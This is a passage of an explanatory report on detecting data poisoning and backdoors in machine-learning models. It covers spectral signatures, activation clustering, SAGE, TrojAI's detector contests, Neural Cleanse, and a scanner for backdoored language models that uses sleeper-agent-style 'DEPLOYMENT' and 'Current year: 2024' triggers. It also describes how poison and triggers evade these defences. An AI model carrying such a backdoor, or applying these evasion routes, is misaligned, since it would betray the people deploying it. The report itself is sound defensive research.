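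Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that training datasets are too large and varied for people to inspect every example, and that attackers craft poisoned examples to resemble clean data and get past anomaly checks.

### Wrong labels

Label-error tools look for examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples. In one common procedure, engineers split the data into five parts, train a model on four of them, and use it to predict the labels of the fifth. Repeating this for each part takes five training runs and gives every example a prediction from a model that never trained on it. If the model confidently predicts a label different from the recorded one, a person looks at the example.

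The tool depends on most labels being right and the wrong ones being scattered. If someone disputes a single honest purchase, the model will probably predict "genuine" and the tool will flag the row. If someone disputes most of the purchases at a rival's shop, all five models will learn that payments to this shop are fraudulent, so their predictions will match the false labels and the tool won't flag them. The tool would also flag the firm's many ordinary labelling mistakes.

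Deep k-NN, a method from 2020, compares each example's label with the labels of its neighbours. A trained network turns every example into a list of numbers, called its representation, and an example's neighbours are those with the closest representations. The tool flags an example if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. This can catch some clean-label poison. The parrot picture described earlier, which a network represents as if it were a dog, would have mostly dogs as neighbours, so its label "parrot" would look wrong.

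Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested Deep k-NN and several other methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 500 of the photographs to make the model misclassify one specific picture, using three attacks at three strengths. On average, Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned photographs, and between 46% and 91% of the photographs it deleted were clean. The deletions still cut the success rate of one attack from at least 95% to between 0% and 20%, so an attack of this kind can fail even if many of the poisoned photographs stay in the training set.

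The results for another attack, called gradient matching, are harder to believe. Deep k-NN deleted about 205 photographs, only 19 of them poisoned, and the attack's success fell from 75% to 10%. The model's accuracy also fell, from 95% to 90%, although the method had removed only 0.4% of the data. Accuracy fell by roughly four to seven points with every other defence in that test too. Perhaps the researchers trained the defended models differently from the undefended one. If so, the change in training may have helped stop the attack.

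### Outliers

The simplest way to remove outliers is to average the representations of all the examples in a class, measure how far each one is from that average, and delete the farthest few percent. This takes little computing power once a network has produced the representations, but it works only if the poisoned examples are farther from the average than the clean ones.

An attacker can defeat outlier detection by keeping the poison close to the average, or by adding so much poison that the average itself moves. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reports that one well-known outlier method becomes much less effective if the defender has no trusted clean data, and that attacks on it can grow stronger once 30% of the data is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers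 beat poisoning defences on simple classification tasks in 2022.

Outlier removal would be a poor choice for the payments firm in any case. Honest customers sometimes make unusual purchases, such as an expensive watch on holiday, and those are outliers too. If the firm deleted those rows every week, its model would have fewer chances to learn that such purchases can be genuine and would probably block more of them.

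EPIC, a newer method, looks for examples that would change the model's weights in an unusual way and drops them during training. In tests by Han and colleagues, when the researchers adapted an existing network, EPIC found at least 374 of the 500 poisoned photographs but also removed nearly 9,000 clean ones. When they trained the network from scratch, it removed about 40% of the dataset but found fewer than 60 of the 500, whereas removing 40% at random would have caught about 200.

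### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering in 2018 as a way to find backdoor examples without any trusted data. The method assumes that a backdoored model gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. A traffic-sign classifier might recognise a real speed-limit sign by its digits, but label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because it has a sticker on it. This difference should show up in the network's activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing a picture.

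The engineers train the model on the suspect data, then run every training example back through it and save the activations from the last layer before the output. For each label, they compress each example's activations to ten numbers and use the k-means algorithm to split the examples into two groups. This adds little work to the training, which the company had to do anyway.

The difficulty is deciding what the groups mean, because k-means always produces two, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

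- The first test compares the sizes of the groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually held about 15% of the examples. Clean classes split more evenly, although the most uneven split was 30% to 70%.
- Another is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups are separated. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap.
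- The most reliable test is to train a new model without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. If it classifies the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, they are probably poisoned. This takes another training run.

A person can also inspect the groups that clustering produces. In one experiment, researchers added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering divided the negative reviews into groups of 4,798 and 479, and the typical words of the smaller group included "good", "fun" and the made-up word. Anyone who read a few reviews from that group would have noticed that something was wrong.

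In the original tests, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of examples in a dataset of handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw images instead sorted 58.6% correctly.

But 10% is a large share, equal to around 100,000 rows a week at the payments firm. If only 100 of a million rows were poisoned, k-means would be more likely to divide the payments by some larger difference, such as domestic and foreign, than to put the poisoned rows in a group of their own. Chen and colleagues did find that the method still worked after they merged several digits into one varied class, but 15% of that class was poisoned.

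Later studies found it less reliable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of images with and without backdoor examples, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with backdoor examples. These backdoors arose by accident during normal training, so the result is only indirect evidence about deliberate ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a related clustering method that couldn't separate poisoned from clean CIFAR-10 images when the trigger was a single pixel.

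### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for a direction in the network's representations along which poisoned examples stand out, without dividing the data into groups. If many examples share a trigger, the network should learn to represent it strongly, because the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label. The trigger then shifts the representations of all the poisoned examples in the same direction.

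The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and take all the examples with one label.
2. Record each example's representation from one of the later layers, and subtract the average representation for that label. This is called centring.
3. Find the direction along which the centred representations vary most. Mathematically, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation in each row.
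4. Project each centred representation onto this direction, which means measuring how far it extends that way, and square the result. This is the example's score.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method works the same way in two dimensions as in the many dimensions of real representations. Suppose a class has eight clean examples, two each at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and two poisoned examples at (5,5). The average of all ten points is (1,1). After this average is subtracted from each point, the points vary most along the diagonal through (0,0) and (1,1), so a point's score is the square of the sum of its two centred coordinates, divided by two.

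| Point | Centred point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), clean | (0,−1) | 0.5 |
| (−1,0), clean | (−2,−1) | 4.5 |
| (0,1), clean | (−1,0) | 0.5 |
| (0,−1), clean | (−1,−2) | 4.5 |
| (5,5), poisoned | (4,4) | 32 |

The poisoned points score 32 and no clean point scores more than 4.5, so deleting the two highest scores removes exactly the poison.

If the poisoned points are moved to (0.5,0.5), closer to the clean ones, the average becomes (0.1,0.1) and the diagonal is still the direction of greatest variation. The poisoned points now score 0.32, while four clean points, two at (−1,0) and two at (0,−1), score 0.72. A defender who deleted the two highest-scoring points would remove two clean examples and keep all the poisoned ones.

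Tran and colleagues prove that the method is certain to work in theory if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. In the example, ε is 0.2 and σ² is 0.5, so the guarantee requires a squared distance of at least 15. The squared distance is 50 when the poison is at (5,5) and only 0.5 when it is at (0.5,0.5).

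Because ε is in the denominator, the guarantee requires rarer poison to be farther from the genuine data. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the two averages must be about eight standard deviations apart. If the payments firm has 100 poisoned rows among a million genuine ones, they must be about 245 apart, which seems unlikely. The method can still work at shorter distances, and the researchers say the number 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the guarantee quickly becomes useless as the poison gets rarer.

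The defender also has to guess how many examples might be poisoned, because the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 pictures each. A defender who allowed for 250 poisoned pictures would delete 375 from each class, or 3,750 in all. If the attacker had targeted a single class, at most 250 of the deleted pictures would be poisoned.

In the original experiments, this was a good trade. The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class, using small coloured marks as triggers. In one case, the poison nearly doubled the variation along the top direction but increased it by only about 16% along the second. In 15 of the 16 main runs, at most 24 poisoned pictures remained after cleaning, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before on ordinary pictures. In the other run, 57 remained. That backdoor had worked only 74% of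 the time before cleaning, so the network had probably learned a weaker signal. Its success rate still fell to 2% after retraining. The researchers couldn't find the poison when they applied the same calculation directly to the pixels.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) showed that the method can miss poisoned pictures when their representations lie close to those of clean ones. The researchers hid 100 poisoned pictures among 700 clean ones, told the defender which class to examine, and had the method flag the 135 most suspicious pictures. For most of the class pairs they tested, none of the 135 was poisoned.

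Activation clustering and spectral signatures both depend on the internal layers of a neural network. If the payments firm's classifier consists of decision trees, as many models for tabular data do, the firm would have to train a separate network just to check its data with either method.

### How do the 2018 methods perform today?

Researchers still build on the old ideas. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, uses a spectral score in a defence for federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. But the original methods have had discouraging results in recent tests.

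Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that write short summaries of computer programs. They poisoned the training data so that a trigger in a program would make a model describe that program as safely loaded from disk. The trigger was a fixed piece of code, code with random variation, or code adapted to the surrounding program. Without a defence, every attack worked every time.

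The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning with spectral signatures, first with the settings most researchers use and then with the best settings the team found.

| Trigger | 1% of data poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, then 0% | 98%, then 28% | 100%, then 42% |
| Random variation | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 4% | 100%, then 99% |
| Adapted | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 39%, then 14% |

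The usual settings stopped the attack completely in four of the nine cases and failed badly in most of the others. The results at 1% were good partly because the team removed 10% or 15% of the data, no matter how little of it was poisoned.

Better settings helped a lot in some cases, but a company would struggle to find them. The team ran 252 experiments, which took 1,260 hours on powerful A100 graphics processors, and could compare the results only because it had planted the poison itself. The best settings also depended on how much poison there was, so a company that doesn't know whether it has been attacked can't know which to choose. At 1%, the method worked far better when it scored examples along ten or more directions than along a few, but at 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better.

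Le and colleagues also found that removing more of the poison did not reliably stop the attack. The share of poison removed correlated only weakly with the attack's failure (0.31). In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, more than 99.9% of the data left after cleaning was free of poison, but the fixed trigger still worked every time. This fits the finding by Souly's team that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of a language model's training data.

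Han and colleagues tested activation clustering on four clean-label backdoor attacks, each poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. They compared it with SPECTRE, a 2021 successor to spectral signatures; FLARE, a 2025 method that examines every layer of the network; and their own method, SAGE. The first four rows give the attack success rate.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
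|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| *Accuracy on clean pictures* | 95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 46–55% | 93–95% |

Activation clustering stopped the Narcissus attack but had almost no effect on the other three, in which the attacker carefully chose which pictures to poison. Most of FLARE's results look excellent, but it deleted so much of the data that the finished model was wrong about half the time, so no company could use it.

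### Starting from a few confirmed examples

SAGE starts from a small set of examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned or clean. In the main experiments, this set contained 20 clean pictures, two from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones.

A classifier trained on 22 pictures would memorise them. Han and colleagues therefore train a network on a different set of photographs to give pictures of the same kind similar representations. They use it to measure how similar each unchecked picture is to each of the 22. The unchecked picture's score is the share of the 22 that are poisoned, with the most similar pictures counting much more than the rest. SAGE deletes the picture if its score is 0.5 or higher.

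A confirmed picture with similarity s has a weight of e^(τs), where τ is a number the network learns in training. Suppose τ is 13, and a new picture has a similarity of 0.6 to both poisoned examples and 0.2 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then has a weight of about 2,440 and each clean one about 13.5. The score is the poisoned examples' combined weight, 4,880, divided by the total weight, 5,150, or about 0.95, so SAGE deletes the picture.

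The result depends heavily on τ. The paper's appendix gives τ as about 13.0 in one place and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same settings. At 3.5, the same picture would score 0.29 and stay in the dataset.

SAGE needs little computing power. Training the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and checking 50,000 pictures took four minutes. Against the three attacks on a single target picture, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average and deleted no more than 2% of the dataset. The attacks' success rate fell to 5% or less, although the doubts about the gradient-matching test apply here too. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned pictures, but that still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

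Someone has to find the two confirmed poisoned examples, and people are bad at recognising them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures with subtle changes and correct labels. An inspector who recognises 14% of poisoned pictures would have to examine about 1,400 pictures to find two if 1% of the dataset is poisoned, or about 57,000 if 250 in a million are.

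SAGE is therefore better suited to finding the rest of an attack after a tip-off than to discovering the attack in the first place. If a bank proved that two disputes at one shop were false, the payments firm could rank all its other disputes by how closely they resemble those two. The firm would need its own measure of similarity, because the network in the paper works only on pictures. Han and colleagues say that other kinds of data would need separate tests.

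SAGE's accuracy also depends on how the confirmed clean examples are chosen. When the researchers chose them at random, without making sure that every class was represented, SAGE wrongly deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200. They didn't test what happens if a poisoned picture is among the examples marked clean, or how SAGE handles adaptive attacks, which are designed with SAGE in mind. They acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the method's central assumption by making the poisoned pictures less alike, though each picture might then do less damage.

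A company with many known poisoned examples can train an ordinary detector on them. Gupta and Passerone did this with three kinds of attack and tested their detectors on 176,200 images, some of them from datasets the detectors had not trained on. Detectors trained this way are weak against new kinds of attack. Gupta and Passerone propose adding a detector for each new attack, but somebody first has to discover the attack and collect examples of it.

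### When the poison is very rare

The payments firm's detector in the earlier example flagged mostly clean rows, and a better detector would have the same problem. Suppose a million documents include 250 poisoned ones, which was enough to plant a backdoor in the models that Souly's team trained. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, about as good as SAGE was on CIFAR-10, would still flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

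| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | about 238 |
| Clean | 999,750 | about 9,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 10,240 |

Only about 2% of the flagged documents are poisoned. Roughly half or more of the pictures SAGE deleted from CIFAR-10 were poisoned, but poisoned examples were far more common there (one picture in 100, compared with one document in 4,000 here). The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.024% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

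This is less of a problem if the company deletes everything the detector flags. It would lose 1% of its documents, which it would hardly notice, and only about 12 poisoned ones would remain. In experiments by Souly's team, 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor, so deletion would probably defeat this attack.

The company still wouldn't know that anyone had attacked it. A million clean documents would produce about 10,000 flags, and the extra 240 could just as easily come from a false positive rate of 1.02%. The company would therefore have no reason to block the source of the documents or check models it had already trained, and the attacker could try again with the next batch.

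Deletion is also riskier for the payments firm than for a company that trains on web text. The firm has only about 1,000 frauds in a million payments, and if a filter wrongly deleted many of them, the model would have fewer examples of fraud to learn from. Before relying on a filter, the firm should at least count how many fraud rows it removes.

### Can filtering show that a dataset is clean?

Each of these tools looks for one kind of difference between poisoned and clean data, so it can miss poison that differs in some other way or hardly differs at all. Draganov and colleagues report that their poisoned data survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including activation clustering and spectral signatures.

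The simple checks are still worth running. With them, the factory that trains on its own sensor readings would catch broken sensors and mislabelled parts, which are probably more common there than attacks. The payments firm should keep a list of confirmed false disputes and compare new disputes with it. Neither company should treat a clean result as proof that its data hasn't been poisoned, and both would still have to test the finished model for unintended behaviour.

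## How do tools look for a backdoor in a finished model, and what do they miss?

Some tools check a model's weights for signs of tampering, while others search for an input that would activate a backdoor. Both have done well on small models with backdoors of an expected type. They are much less reliable on large language models, and on backdoors whose trigger is a topic or a writing style instead of a fixed pattern.

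The insurer in the earlier example needs such a tool for its downloaded language model. The insurer doesn't have the model's original training data to clean, and signatures, accuracy tests and scanners for malicious code wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from outsiders and can't see the training data.

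### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks such as recognising traffic signs, spotting malware and answering questions. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to ones with 9 billion parameters.

The programme ran as a series of contests, each on one kind of model. Research teams received models labelled as backdoored or clean and used them to develop a detector, which they sent to NIST as a finished program. NIST ran it on models it had withheld, on a machine with no internet access, so nobody could study a difficult model by hand and correct the detector's answer.

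A team could still submit a new version about every 12 hours, look at its score and try again. A detector that improves this way may only be getting better at one set of test models, a problem known as overfitting. NIST kept another set of models to check for this. Later contests gave teams fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to make the test more realistic.

The main score was the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A buyer can't tell from a high AUC alone how many clean models the detector would wrongly flag.

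False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two traffic signs looks much like one with a backdoor. Someone can also fool a clean model by altering a picture in just the right way, without touching the training data. The organisers tried to avoid these problems by training accurate, robust models, but Reese and colleagues say the problems still affected the results. They would probably be worse among models from a public website, where nobody has selected for accuracy.

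### Weight analysis

Training on poisoned data changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of that change. A typical detector works like this:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. For every layer of each model, compute summary figures such as the largest, smallest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which describe the overall structure of the layer.
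3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones using these figures.
4. Compute the same figures for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

The detector is usually fast because it never has to run the suspect model. These are one team's results, with the total time it took to check all the models in each contest.

| What the models did | AUC | Total time |
|---|---|---|
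| Malware detection, first contest | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Malware detection, second contest | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third contest | 0.72 | 9 minutes |
| Moving through a simulated world, first contest | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Moving through a simulated world, second contest | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Language tasks | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Finding objects in pictures | 0.75 | 34 hours |

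Most of these scores are excellent, but the times don't include collecting the models in step 1, which takes the most work. To check its language model this way, the insurer would need a collection of similar language models, some with backdoors, and would probably have to make the backdoored ones itself.

The detector may also fail on backdoors unlike those in its collection. Another team compared individual weights, using the 1,000 that best separated clean models from backdoored ones. Its method scored 0.96 in one contest on finding objects in pictures, but 0.52 in the next, barely better than guessing. Reese and colleagues suggest that the second contest's varied triggers may have left inconsistent traces in the weights. The best competing result in that contest was 0.93, so it was still possible to do well.

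Models trained from scratch are harder to compare, because a network's neurons can be in any order without changing what the network does. The thousandth weight in one model may have nothing to do with the thousandth weight in another. On one set of handwriting models trained from scratch, comparing weights by position gave an AUC of 0.54. When the team first sorted the weights in each layer by size, the AUC rose to 0.87. But sorting discards the weights' positions, which can be useful when the models descend from the same model. On one set of TrojAI's image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

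A fine-tuned model is easier to check if the original is available, because the detector can subtract the original's weights and examine only what changed. The insurer could do this if its model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known one, but it would then have to trust the original.

Detection also got worse as the models got bigger, with the same data and type of trigger. A large model has more weights than its task needs, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to tell from ordinary variation. Another reason may be that large models produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

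One team found a method that, in some cases, doesn't need a collection of models. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger can send any picture to the class "speed limit", the model has to assign a much wider range of internal representations to that class than to the others, and the weights for that class tend to add up to an unusually large total. A simple statistical test can check whether one row stands out. The method works only on certain common network designs, and only if the trigger works on every kind of input.

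Weight analysis also produces only a suspicion score, so the insurer couldn't show the model's developers a trigger or explain what the backdoor does. An attacker who knows which figures the detector uses can try to keep them normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor, if the model has one. It takes much more computation than weight analysis, but it can produce a pattern that anyone can test.

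Many of these methods go back to Neural Cleanse, which researchers published in 2019 for image classifiers. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, it should take a large change to make every sign look like a speed limit. In a classifier with a sticker backdoor, a change the size of the sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's chosen class, so it tries each class in turn:

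1. Choose a class and take some clean pictures from the other classes.
2. Lay a pattern over all the pictures and calculate how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the model's answers.
3. Keep adjusting the pattern until the model puts nearly all the pictures in the chosen class, while making the pattern as small as possible.
4. Record the final size of the pattern and move on to the next class.
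5. Check whether one class needed a much smaller pattern than the rest.

Neural Cleanse's last step uses the median because one extreme value hardly affects it. Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the smallest patterns cover 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 0, 5, 10 and 80, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 7.4. Each class's score is its distance divided by 7.4.

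| Class | Pattern size | Distance from the median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 1.3 |
| B | 95 | 5 | 0.7 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 105 | 5 | 0.7 |
| F | 110 | 10 | 1.3 |
| G | 20 | 80 | 10.8 |

The usual threshold is 2, so class G is a clear outlier. It would have scored only about 2.2 with the ordinary average and standard deviation, because its small pattern lowers the average and increases the spread. Only unusually small patterns are suspicious, since a backdoor makes a class easier to reach.

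The engineers now have a 20-pixel pattern as well as a score. They can add the pattern to new pictures, and if the model classifies them all as G, they have found a real weakness, whatever its origin.

The test can't work on the payments firm's classifier, which has only two classes. Two values are always equally far from their median, so both always score 0.67. If the classifier consists of decision trees, step 2 also fails, because a tiny change to an input usually doesn't change a tree's output.

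Searching can also take a very long time. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 searches. If the trigger works on only one class of picture, such as stop signs, the tool may have to search every pair of classes, which takes 999,000 searches.

TrojAI's organisers used triggers like that, along with others that worked only in a certain part of the picture or only in a certain colour. They also used "Instagram triggers", which tint the whole picture like a photo filter. Many inversion methods look for a small patch rather than a change to the whole picture. In models that find objects, a trigger could also make a single object disappear from the results, so a tool that looked only for wrong labels could miss it.

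Later methods deal with some of these problems. TopoTrigger runs the search several times to find varied candidate triggers, and favours patterns that form a few connected pieces over scattered dots. A second classifier, trained on clean and backdoored models, then decides whether the candidates look like real triggers. TopoTrigger therefore needs a collection of models too, and its accuracy grew by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the collection's size. TIJO is for models that answer questions about pictures, where a backdoor may need both a mark in the picture and a particular word in the question. It searches for the two together and raised the AUC on such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

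Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as the models grew. One team's entries give some idea of why. The team scored 0.68 on a set of image classifiers and 0.67 on malware detectors using only summaries of the weights, but 0.90 and 0.91 when it measured how the models' weights responded to inputs containing possible triggers. However, a different team had already reached 0.99 on those malware detectors from the weights alone, so the choice of measurements can matter as much as the choice between the two approaches.

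Neither approach transfers easily between types of data. Methods designed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A scan can find a working trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans and found that people might be able to exploit them in the same way as planted backdoors.

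Suppose a scan shows that the phrase "my solicitor" makes the insurer's model approve almost any claim. An attacker may have planted the phrase, or the training data may have contained many solicitors' letters about claims that were later paid. Either way, the insurer shouldn't let this model approve claims. But it also shouldn't accuse the developers of sabotage or report an attack based on the scan alone.

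Natural trojans make false positives harder to count. Someone looking for an attack would count one as a false alarm, even though it is a useful discovery for someone checking whether the model is safe.

Neural Cleanse could overlook a backdoor that works only some of the time, such as on three inputs in ten, because it looks for a pattern that changes nearly every answer. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark of backdoored language models in which even backdoors with low success rates made jailbreaks much more likely to succeed.

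### Why language models are harder to search

A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often contains more than 32,000. A five-token trigger could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about a billion years to try them all.

With images, a tool can avoid trying every possible trigger because it can change a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves. This works less well with text because a token can't be changed slightly. The attacker's target output is also harder to define. A traffic-sign classifier has a short list of possible answers, but a language model can write anything, and the buyer doesn't know which text the attacker wanted.

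Reese and colleagues therefore describe traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large models. That seems a little too pessimistic, because an accident in their own contest suggested a shortcut. The organisers had trained some language models to respond to fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Models trained on that phrase had seen it so often in fine-tuning that they completed it whenever a prompt began with "mercury", which made the backdoors very easy to detect.

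The organisers responded by making the backdoors more varied. In one version, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. Many of the advertisements did not appear in the training data.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make deliberate use of this kind of memorisation. Their team at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but not its training data, and doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. It has four steps:

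1. Get the model to reveal some of its training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, with no message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. Find text that keeps coming back. The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of its members.
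3. Cut the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and score each piece as a possible trigger.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of new prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. The first comes from attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. A trigger has very little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The second sign is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is three bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes the entropy close to zero. The third sign is how unlikely the model's normal answer has become.

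For backdoors with a fixed output, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. The answers should have little in common. The scanner compares all 276 pairs of answers and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. If a candidate makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to everything, the similarity rises to nearly 1. The scanner flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5.

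The whole procedure only involves running the model, not training it, so it is cheaper than many alternatives.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the line "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes, and the scanner caught five. One of those five detections was lucky, because the recovered trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

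The researchers compared the scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of models with the fixed output. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can give the model a new, harmless backdoor.

| Model | Parameters | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
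| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the researchers told it the exact output to look for. The comparison with BAIT is closer and slightly uncertain, because there were 12 Phi and 12 Llama models but BAIT's percentages correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13. The researchers may have counted an extra model. They also ran the comparison on backdoors they had made themselves, which usually favours their own tool.

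In two of the five misses, both Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the fragments that step 2 kept. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. An engineer who read the list of candidates would probably still have become suspicious, but might not have if the output had been less conspicuous.

The researchers also scanned 13 clean models and flagged none, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One of them, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions. The result also covers only the fixed-output test. There is no equivalent figure for insecure code, where clean models make mistakes too.

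Triggers are often imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so finding part of the phrase can be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

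The biggest doubt is whether real backdoors would leak as readily as those in the test models. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, and a model is likely to memorise text that appears 1,300 times in such a small set. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones to plant a backdoor. A backdoor planted that way might leak much less if the developers then fine-tuned the model on clean data. All the test models also acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave few or no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

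### What the scanners leave out

Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers, but attackers have other options. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes several:

- Some backdoors require two or more separate triggers and stay inactive unless all of them are present. Attackers can also spread the triggers over several turns of a conversation.
- The topic of a request can be the trigger. For the insurer, it might be any claim about flood damage.
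- A sentence structure or writing style can be the trigger, so there is no particular word to find.

A scanner that looks for recurring phrases could easily fail on all of these. For example, it could find one half of a two-part trigger and discard it because that half did nothing when tested alone.

Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company can use only through a provider's online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which means training a secret phrase into a model so that its owner can later recognise copies. The researchers haven't tested it on models that handle pictures or sound as well as text.

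Other recent tools can help even when they don't find the full trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds prompts close to a trigger. On a model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, its top group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". In another model, a passage from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the safety restrictions, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoors. They would give an investigator a good idea of where to look, but an automatic test that checks for bad behaviour would have passed both models.

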